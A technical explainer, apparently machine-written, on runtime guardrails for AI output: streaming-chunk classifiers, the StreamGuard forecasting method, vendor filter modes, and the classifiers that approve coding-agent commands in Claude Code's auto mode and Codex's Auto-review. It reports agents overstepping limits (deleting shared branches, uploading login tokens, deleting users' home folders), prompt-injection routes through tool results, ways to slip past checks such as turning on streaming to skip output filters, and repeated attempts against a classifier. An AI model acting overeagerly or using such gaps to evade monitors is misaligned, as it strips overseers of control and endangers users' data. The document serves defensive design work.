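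Smaller chunks make the first words appear sooner, but chunks that are too small queue up for checking. The first 10-token chunk would appear after half a second, but the model writes the next 10 tokens in 0.2 seconds and each check takes 0.3 seconds. With one check at a time, the last words would arrive after 12.2 seconds. The shortest chunk that avoids a queue is *r*/*g*, or 15 tokens here.

A reader waits 1.3 seconds for the first chunk and hardly at all after that. The first chunk's 50 tokens are roughly 37 words, which take about nine seconds to read at four words a second, and by then the whole response has arrived.

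Checking alongside generation removes even that delay, but the model writes another 0.3/0.02 = 15 tokens while a check is running. To limit the user to 15 tokens after a harmful one, the host must start a new check at every token, with 15 in progress at once. If the host runs one check at a time, a harmful token can appear just after a check has started. Only the next check will cover that token, so the user may receive about 30 more tokens before that check finishes.

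The harm from releasing 15 tokens before a stop depends on what they contain. About 11 words reveal little of a long set of harmful instructions, but an account number fits easily into 15 tokens, so the user would have all of it. The application can delete text from the screen, perhaps before anyone reads it, but it can't take text back from a program that has already received it. Checking text while releasing it is therefore a poor choice for secrets and for any response that goes to another system.

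A check after the event can't prevent disclosure at all. It can still alert staff, or stop the user's next request.

### What a partial text does to the verdict

Holding a response until it is complete lets the classifier check it in full context, whereas a short chunk may be misleading. For example, a bank's assistant might write, "Give your password to anyone who phones and you could lose your savings." If the chunk ends after "phones", a classifier that receives only that chunk could reasonably flag it as bad advice. Chunking can also cause a check to miss something it should catch. If an eight-digit account number is split across two chunks, a pattern that looks for eight digits matches neither half.

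One remedy is to include some earlier text with each chunk. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails by default checks 200 tokens at a time together with the 50 tokens before them, according to the engineering blog post *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026). The overlap lets the check find the split account number when the second chunk arrives, but the user already has the first few digits by then. In the example, waiting for 200 tokens would also delay the first words to 4.3 seconds.

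The host could instead resubmit everything written so far with each new chunk. For eight chunks of 50 tokens, the classifier would process 1,800 tokens in total rather than 400. Each check would include all the preceding text, but still none of the text that follows.

Researchers disagree about the best size for a chunk. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it, on the grounds that checks at chunk boundaries act too late. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens are only fragments of meaning, and that judging them produces unstable decisions and frequent false positives. It checks each complete sentence while the model continues writing, and releases the sentence once it passes. A sentence usually makes sense by itself, and in the example a 25-token sentence would appear after a modest wait of 0.8 seconds.

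The earlier formula for wrong blocks over many checks partly supports *SentGuard*'s objection. At a false positive rate of 0.5% with independent errors, the host would stop 4% of harmless responses with eight checks and 87% with a check at every token. Requiring two flags in a row would cut the 87% to about 1%. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so their errors are correlated and the real differences are smaller, but a token-level check still needs a rule of this kind.

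A monitor's accuracy on unfinished responses also depends on how it was trained. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, point out that earlier attempts to stop a response midway used classifiers trained on finished responses, which were less accurate on unfinished ones. They trained a monitor with labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses. It reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of at least 0.95 after an average of 18% of the tokens. In a 400-token response, that would be 72 tokens, or about 1.4 seconds of writing. The average depends on where the harm begins, because no monitor can catch harm this early in a response that turns harmful only in its last paragraph.

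Even a well-trained monitor cannot see the part of a response that has not been written yet. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this is why streaming guards block sensitive but harmless text too often and become less reliable against jailbreaks.

### Forecasting harm from the first words

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, try to make up for the missing text by estimating how the response is likely to continue. Their classifier, StreamGuard, returns a score between 0 and 1 after each token. If *x* is the user's request, *y* the response so far and *z* a possible continuation, the score estimates

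average over likely *z* of harm(*x*, *y* followed by *z*)

The StreamGuard paper gives "To build a bomb, first you must" as an example of a partial response. Those words contain no instructions yet, so a classifier that waits for a violation may pass them. StreamGuard should give them a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

To train StreamGuard, the researchers cut responses off at many points and had four language models each write four continuations from every point. Another guard model scored the 16 completed responses, and the average became the target for that point. If it scored 12 as fully harmful and four as harmless, the target would be 0.75. Once deployed, StreamGuard reads the text and returns a score without writing any continuations. A score above 0.5 counts as a flag, and two flags in a row stop the response.

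The researchers set this method against three others:

- **Finding the boundary.** A guard such as *Qwen3Guard-Stream* judges each token of the response as safe, controversial or unsafe. It learns from examples that mark where a response first became unsafe, and those marks are expensive to produce.
- **Predicting the final label.** Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from partial responses that carry the label of the finished one. If the finished response is harmful, even an opening such as "The" then counts as harmful in training.
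- **Reading the model's internal activations.** *Kelp* (2025) uses numbers that the generating model has already computed while writing. This is quick, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model normally lacks, and the detector works only with the model for which its developers trained it.

Kavumba and colleagues ran a direct comparison only with the Qwen guard. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter versions, with the Qwen guard at its strict setting.

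| Result | StreamGuard | Qwen guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Harmful responses flagged later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Harmful responses never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless responses flagged, on a set chosen to look harmful | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average F1 on six sets of responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |

Of 813 harmful responses, StreamGuard missed about 40 and the Qwen guard that checks partial text missed about 64, with almost the same rate of false alarms. A Qwen guard of the same size that reads only finished responses averaged an F1 of 83.6, about three points higher than the one that checks partial text. StreamGuard scored roughly halfway between the two. It starts from a different language model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that checking partial text needn't be much less accurate than checking the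 whole response.

The timing result is easier to overrate because a flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of the harmful sentence, when the user may already have read most of that sentence. In 91% of the test responses, the harmful sentence was the first one. The test therefore shows how quickly StreamGuard reacts to responses that are harmful from the start, but provides little evidence about long responses that begin harmlessly and become harmful later.

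A forecast also depends on which models wrote the continuations. When Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote all of them, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the harmful responses on time and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the harmless ones. When a Qwen model wrote them all, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. If a company's own model refuses more often than either, StreamGuard would probably cut off some responses that were about to become refusals.

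Training on the worst of the 16 continuations, instead of the mean, reduced misses from 4.9% to 3.8% but raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%. That tradeoff may suit a public chatbot that handles dangerous subjects but not a hospital's assistant, where many harmless answers sound alarming. All five researchers worked at SB Intuitions, which developed StreamGuard, and no other group has yet confirmed the results.

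### When the check is faster than the model

For delay, Kavumba and colleagues divide the time for one check by the time the model takes to write one token. In the notation used above, this ratio is ρ = *r*/*g*, and the number of further tokens that reach the user before the stop is

max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ means ρ rounded up. For a 0.3-second check and 20 milliseconds per token, ρ is 15 and the formula gives 14. The earlier figure was 15 because it included the token due at the very moment the verdict arrives, which the formula treats as stopped.

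Seven versions of StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per check on NVIDIA H100 processors, averaged over 100 runs. A generating model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and one with 70 billion took 99.2. The ratio of check time to time per token was 0.243 to 0.969 for the smaller generator and 0.024 to 0.096 for the larger, so on average each verdict arrived before the next token.

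The user can still receive some harmful text, because the tokens that led to the verdict are already on the screen, including the extra one needed for two flags in a row. The timings are also averages, and individual checks vary. At a ratio of 0.969, the average check finishes only 0.3 milliseconds before the next token, so a slightly slower one would let that token out.

A hosted service will take longer than a guard running on a dedicated processor. Microsoft estimates that Foundry's guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each checkpoint. At 20 milliseconds per token, the ratio of check time to token time would be between 2.5 and 5, and two to four more tokens would be released before the check finished.

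Making a check faster gains nothing once it can keep up with the model. The smallest StreamGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, took 2.4 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses chosen to look harmful. A version with 1 billion parameters took 3.7 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 5.2%. Both are much faster than a model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so the larger version is the better choice for such a model.

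### What products do with streamed responses

Some products hold the whole response until it has been checked. F5's *Streaming support* describes a security gateway that does this even when the application has asked for streaming, and then returns the response in one piece. Microsoft's ACS adapter for OpenAI's agent framework has a similar effect because it blocks the streaming method.

By default, Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models for other companies, check each chunk of a response before releasing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that Azure buffers each chunk, runs the filter on it and returns it only if it passes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same approach and calls it "synchronous mode".

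Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, in which the user receives text immediately while the filter runs in the background. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, said Azure's version would soon enter public preview, and it is now generally available. Azure guarantees that its filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is about 250 tokens at four characters per token, or more than half of the response in the example. The application then has to remove the text from the user's screen itself.

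In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives the words one by one. The filter then reports protected material in a stretch of about 990 characters that the service has already sent. Microsoft warns that material flagged this late may fall outside its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims.

Bedrock's asynchronous mode blocks later chunks once it finds a problem, but AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode. The host can still deny the rest of the response but can no longer transform the part it has shown. A rule that removes account numbers from an assistant's answers therefore needs the synchronous mode.

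Developers notice the delay in the default mode. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a toolkit used to build AI applications, describes Azure's streaming as slow and "in big chunks". One solution it passes on from users is to switch to the asynchronous filter, but Azure then no longer checks text before sending it.

TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway to models and tools, doesn't check streamed responses. Its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* states that output guardrails need the complete text, so the gateway skips them whenever a request contains the setting `"stream": true`. Checks on the user's input still run. Even if an administrator has set a rule to block responses containing account numbers, a programmer can bypass it by turning on streaming in a request. TrueFoundry tells customers who need output checks to turn streaming off, and also suggests that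 the application check the assembled response after the stream ends.

DefenseClaw, a gateway from Cisco, checks streamed text only with fixed patterns. In the mode that blocks, it holds the first 1,024 bytes, scans them, and then scans again whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. Cisco says it uses patterns because a language-model judge is too slow to run on every chunk. Patterns can find a password or a card number, but they will miss harmful advice written in ordinary words.

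DefenseClaw inspects the full text once more when the response is complete. That inspection can include a language-model judge, but by default Cisco sets the checks on responses to "patterns only". Cisco notes that this setting can also call its remote inspection service if the customer has configured it. The gateway is also off by default, and when a customer turns it on, it first records verdicts without enforcing them.

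Products measure their buffers in bytes, characters or tokens, so they are hard to compare. The next table converts several settings to the example's terms, at 20 milliseconds and four characters per token. It includes two smaller buffers. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the guide to a gateway plug-in that sends text to Amazon's filter, gives 50 tokens as an example, although the plug-in checks only input by default. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters for agents on Bedrock.

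| Setting | Approximate tokens | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock agents, 50 characters | 12 | First words after 0.55 s |
| Kong's example, 50 tokens | 50 | First words after 1.3 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, 200 tokens | 200 | First words after 4.3 s |
| DefenseClaw's first buffer, 1,024 bytes | 256 | First words after about 5.1 s |
| Azure's asynchronous signal, 1,000 characters | 250 | Up to 5 s of text shown before the stop |

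The first four rows assume that each check takes 0.3 seconds, except for DefenseClaw, whose patterns should take almost no time. Bedrock's short interval gives the quickest start, but this response would need 32 checks. Run one at a time at 0.3 seconds each, they would delay the last words until nearly 10 seconds had passed. DefenseClaw keeps the user waiting longest, even though it runs the simplest check.

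### Why a tool call has to be complete

A model also writes a tool call token by token, but releasing part of it early is no use, because a mail program can't send half an email. The host can therefore hold the whole call and check it without delaying any text that a user is waiting to read. In the example, a 60-token call takes 1.2 seconds to write, and the check delays the email by 0.3 seconds.

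A partial call is also much easier to misjudge than partial prose. The model may write an approved supplier in the "to" field and then an outside address in the "cc" field. A refund of 10 may become a refund of 1,000 two characters later. The check therefore has to wait until the last field is complete before allowing the call.

A check can sometimes deny a tool call before the model has finished writing it. For example, if a rule requires every recipient to be on an approved list and the first one is not, nothing the model adds can make the call acceptable. The host could stop the model there and save the cost of the remaining tokens, but the saving is small and requires extra code. DefenseClaw's blocking mode is simpler. It passes ordinary text on during the stream but holds all the pieces of a tool call until it has inspected the complete call.

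### Input checks that finish too late

Unlike the response, the user's request is complete from the start, so the host can check it while the model begins to answer. TrueFoundry does this with checks that only pass or block a request, and cancels the model's work if one fails. Checks that rewrite the request, for instance to remove personal data, must finish before the model starts. TrueFoundry says the parallel checks add no wait before the first token if they all pass.

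An agent may run tools while a check is still in progress. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), warns that when a check runs in parallel, which is the default, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time the check fails.

Suppose an employee makes a request that the company forbids, and the input check takes 2 seconds while the model is running. The model writes the 60-token tool call in 1.2 seconds, and the mail tool sends the email straight away. The check finishes 0.8 seconds later, too late to stop the email. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` in OpenAI's SDK makes the check run first. The host would then send no email for a forbidden request, but an email for a permitted request would leave after 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2.

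A third design would start the input check and the model together but make the mail tool wait for the check's verdict. It would send a permitted email after 2 seconds and never send a forbidden one. The only waste would be the tokens the model wrote for blocked requests. The SDK's setting offers just the two modes, so a developer would have to build this, perhaps by having the check on the mail tool wait for the input check.

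Like the `input` checkpoint in ACS, even a blocking input check covers only the first text the agent receives. In OpenAI's SDK, it runs only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

The SDK's tool checks apply to tools that developers define as functions, but not to OpenAI's hosted tools or to the built-in tools that run shell commands, operate a computer or edit files. Some of these can do far more damage than a mail program. A developer who has put a check on every function may still have none on the shell tool, which needs an approval step or a control outside the SDK.

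A check in front of a tool also needs a time limit. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review times out. TrueFoundry offers that setting too, but it calls a different one "the safest default". That one blocks requests when the check finds a violation but lets them through if the check itself fails. The setting is separate for each guardrail, so a company can let chat answers through during an outage and still hold outgoing email.

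## Measurements from coding agents in daily use

Coding agents are hard to check at runtime because an agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon while its user does something else. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a classifier that approves or blocks these commands in place of the user, and both published results based partly on their own employees' work. The two designs differ in which actions they check and what the classifier may read.

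Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running most commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off or confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that its commands can reach. A sandbox needs new settings for each new kind of work, and turning the prompts off leaves no protection. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off.

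### Three tiers of action in auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to correct a rounding error in an invoicing program and push (upload) the fix to the company's shared code repository. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and commands the user has chosen always to allow | Run at once |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | Run at once |
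| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere, and starting a subagent (a second agent that takes over part of the work) | Wait for the classifier |

The agent can find the error and edit the file without delay, but it must wait for the classifier's decision before running the tests or pushing the code. Edits skip the classifier because the developer can review and undo them through version control.

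A user's own rules can weaken this arrangement. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` in effect allows any program. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode suspends broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as one allowing a single test command. Even a narrow rule can let a dangerous option through, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, though commands that used to run instantly then have to wait.

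### One model, asked twice

The classifier is a two-stage cascade that uses a single language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in one token. If it flags the action, it gets the same text in the second stage, but with a final instruction to reason in writing before it decides. Since only that instruction changes, the system can reuse almost all the processing from the first stage.

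Anthropic wrote most of the instructions, and they are the same for every customer. They tell the model to judge a command by what it would do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the model must consider the script's contents. It must judge a chain of commands as one action. It must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

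An organisation can fill in three slots within this text:

- **Environment** lists the code repositories, storage and internal services that count as inside the company. By default, only the repository in use does.
- **Block rules** name forbidden kinds of action. The March version came with more than twenty, including mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and sending internal data outside.
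- **Exceptions** allow harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

Companies write the entries in ordinary English. Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard rules, which nothing overrides, and soft rules, which an exception or a specific request from the user can override. Even a developer's personal exception can override a soft rule that the company set. This is looser than the OBPE design, in which an agent's policy could only narrow the data owner's. A company that wants a firm limit has to use a hard rule or, better, a permission rule that Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier.

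### What the classifier never receives

In the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all of the agent's prose and tool output.

The check withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because the agent might use it to justify its own action. For example, an agent about to delete a shared folder could write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, and a classifier that read the claim might allow the deletion. The check also withholds tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives only the user's request about invoices and the command that uploads the passwords, which is enough for it to block the upload.

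The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where the details of an action came from. Suppose the user says "cancel my stuck job", and the agent lists the jobs and finds exactly one that belongs to this user. The classifier receives a command to cancel job abc123, a name that appears nowhere in the user's messages. It can't distinguish a correct lookup from a guess, so a strict classifier will block both. ActGov's rules, by contrast, relied on where such details came from.

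Anthropic tested other inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at detecting a set of real dangerous actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to follow. Leaving out the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier in the current version also receives the project's standing instructions, which the developer keeps in a file called `CLAUDE.md`. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. This check is useful because a developer can't recover changes that version control never recorded.

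The agent, unlike the classifier, has to read web pages and files to do its work, so a separate probe scans tool results before they reach the agent. If a result resembles a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning but still lets the text through. An attack has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and then produce a command that the classifier labels as safe and in line with the user's request.

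A subagent's instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's request to the classifier. If the main agent told a subagent to delete a database, the deletion would seem fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end and attaches a warning to its report if something looks wrong.

### After a denial

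When Claude Code blocks a command, the session continues. The agent receives the denial as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". For example, if a push to the company's main branch fails the check, the agent might push to a separate branch and ask a colleague to review it.

Claude Code escalates to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. These limits would be unworkable with the fast filter alone, because at its measured false positive rate of 8.5%, a session of entirely harmless work would reach 20 denials after about 235 checked calls. At the full pipeline's rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Errors are not independent; if they were, three wrong denials in a row would almost never happen. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier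 lacks information about the systems at the user's company. In that case, it will block every attempt to use the same legitimate server.

Both limits also restrict an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous. The classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. If each attempt independently had that chance of being missed, an agent would succeed within three attempts 16% of the time and within 20 attempts 69% of the time. The second figure is probably too high because real attempts would resemble one another, but the risk from repeated attempts is why a limit is needed.

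Unattended runs have less protection at these limits than they used to. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, unless the developer has set up another way to request permission. This allows an overnight job to continue after a false alarm, but it also gives an agent under an attacker's control more attempts.

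If the check returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so auto mode fails closed. Even when it works normally, the check adds delay. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that the effect on tool calls may be small, but gives no figure in seconds. Under the earlier formula for cascades, if the fast filter took half a second and the written reasoning five seconds, harmless calls would wait 0.9 seconds on average, because only 8.5% of them need the second stage.

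### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

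In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A language model or program generated the leaks, many of which were disguised.

The second stage releases harmless calls far more often than dangerous ones, as a cascade requires. It cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the fast filter had flagged. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the filter had caught.

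Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Assume, as before, that they make up one in 1,000. Out of 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks and let through about 10 additional dangerous actions. It therefore reduces total harm unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a wrong block. Failing to block the deletion of a scratch file clearly isn't that harmful, but failing to block the deletion of a customer database may well be, so a company might prefer to use only the fast filter for that kind of command.

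The 17% figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Nine misses out of 52 is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%, at 95% confidence. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs of the test, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

There is also reason to expect somewhat worse results on new cases. The 52 actions aren't a held-out test, because Anthropic tuned the fast filter on them and used them to compare versions of the classifier's input. They also leave out dangerous actions that people failed to notice, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

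The false positive rate is based on far more data, but its meaning depends on what the 10,000 calls were. Anthropic doesn't say whether they include file reads and edits, which never reach the classifier. If half of them were reads and edits, the classifier would have blocked 0.8% of the harmless calls it examined. Another company could have more false positives at first, until it has listed its own servers and repositories as trusted. The figures describe the March version. Claude Code now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default for the classifier requests it sends itself, and in some sessions Anthropic's servers run the check instead.

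### Why the classifier misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting a colleague's review), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of the next. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

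The current rules, as written, set a stricter test of consent. A user who says "you can force-push" hasn't authorized a force-push, because the message must also name the branch. Permission also normally covers only one action. Anthropic hasn't published a new result for the 52 actions, so the effect on misses is unknown.

A miss rate of 17% is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all the prompts, as users did at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads each command. Some customers divide their work accordingly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who likes auto mode for routine jobs but checks every tool call by hand in sessions that touch production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set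 auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

### Auto-review and the edge of the sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox. By default, the operating system lets them write only inside the project's workspace and gives them no network access. Everything within those limits runs without a check. The agent has to ask before going beyond them, such as to download something or change a file elsewhere.

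*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI replaced the person who answered those requests. Some users had switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the prompts. Others had written rules so broad that the boundary restricted little. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with `python`, and one had permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no restrictions.

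Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends each request to another Codex agent, which at launch ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

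The reviewer rates the risk of the action and how clearly the user authorised it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex then handles the action. Low-risk and medium-risk actions may proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation, and the policy always denies critical-risk actions. Codex also blocks the action if the review crashes, returns something unreadable or times out. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

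After a denial, the agent receives the reason and must either find a substantially safer route or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still deny it after considering the approval. In ACS, a person's approval of an escalated action is final.

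Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. The proportions depend heavily on how the sandbox is set up. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes company settings that allow common read-only commands and familiar websites in advance and block a public text-sharing site, so none of these requests needs a reviewer's judgement. A company with a tighter sandbox or less predictable work would send more requests to review.

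### What Auto-review caught in tests

To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. Real traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so they tested safety on synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed from injected instructions.

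The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That explanation is reasonable, but it means part of the difference between the two figures depends on what counts as an attack. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error like the one for Anthropic's 52 actions.

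On another test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1% of the hard cases. A case counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. This is an easier standard than stopping the harmful action itself, because a rejection could come after the damage or concern a different step.

OpenAI's 90.3% comes from synthetic cases, whereas Anthropic's 83% for overeager actions comes from real ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's classifier caught 94% of synthetic leaks. The uncertainty in the 83% is also wide enough to include OpenAI's figure.

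Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. It also isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Where each design is blind

Auto mode selects actions to check by the kind of tool, whereas Auto-review checks an action only when it reaches a boundary, so each misses actions that the other would examine.

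| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the classifier | File reads, edits in the project, narrowly allowed commands | Everything the sandbox and its rules permit, including shell commands |
| Evidence withheld from the classifier | The agent's prose and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

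Suppose the agent tries to run a shell command that deletes a folder of unsaved notes inside the project. Codex runs the command without review because it stays within the workspace. Auto mode sends the command to the classifier with a warning that the folder contains unsaved work.

Suppose an attacker has hidden code in a project's tests that sends passwords to an outside server, and the agent runs those tests. The command that starts them looks ordinary, so auto mode's classifier may well approve it, or a narrow rule might let it skip the classifier. The hidden code can then use the network unless the developer has added a sandbox. In Codex's default setting, the operating system blocks the connection whatever the command looks like. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands that works alongside auto mode, and using both covers more than either does alone.

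Neither design reviews ordinary edits to project files, so an agent can add a security flaw to the invoicing program without a classifier examining the edit as it happens. Auto mode can review the change later, when the agent saves it to the repository's history or pushes it, and its current rules cover changes that would leak secrets once they run. Codex keeps the folder that holds that history read-only, so the agent normally has to ask to leave the sandbox to save a change there.

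The two companies also made opposite choices about whether the checking model sees tool results. Auto-review's reviewer can read the output of the job list and confirm that job abc123 belongs to the user, which auto mode's classifier can't do, but it may also read instructions planted in that output. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier did worse when it was given tool results, but it was also given the agent's prose, and the test covered overeager actions, not planted instructions. Anthropic later commissioned an outside company to run the same planted instructions against both products. That comparison can't isolate the effect of showing tool results either, because the products also differed in their models and other safeguards.

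The sandbox and Auto-review protect only the sessions that use them. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the handful of cases he and his colleagues investigated most commonly involved Full Access mode with neither turned on. The model had tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one and then deleted the real one by mistake. A sandbox limited to the project would have stopped that deletion, because the home folder lies outside the project.

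### Why a high approval rate says little about safety

A reviewer that approved everything would have an approval rate of 100%. In general, with *b* for the share of requests that are dangerous, *f* for the false positive rate and *m* for the miss rate,

approval rate = (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*

Approval rates measure friction, meaning how often the check blocks requests, but when dangerous requests are rare, they barely reflect how many of those the check catches. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer blocks 0.9% of the legitimate ones, it approves 99.0% of all requests when it catches every dangerous one and 99.1% when it misses them all.

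Another limitation of OpenAI's 99.1% is that users had already approved every request in the sample, and may have approved some without reading them. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are surely harmless, so a high acceptance rate is expected, but the contrast suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission prompts. If a user approved a dangerous command and Auto-review correctly denied it, the denial would count as a mistake in this test.

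Counting denials has the same weakness. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts contained a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with about 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Someone would have to read the denials to find out how many were right.

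Other published gains are also about friction. Vorwerck says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic says that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the developers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. However, the most active developers may have been the first to switch.

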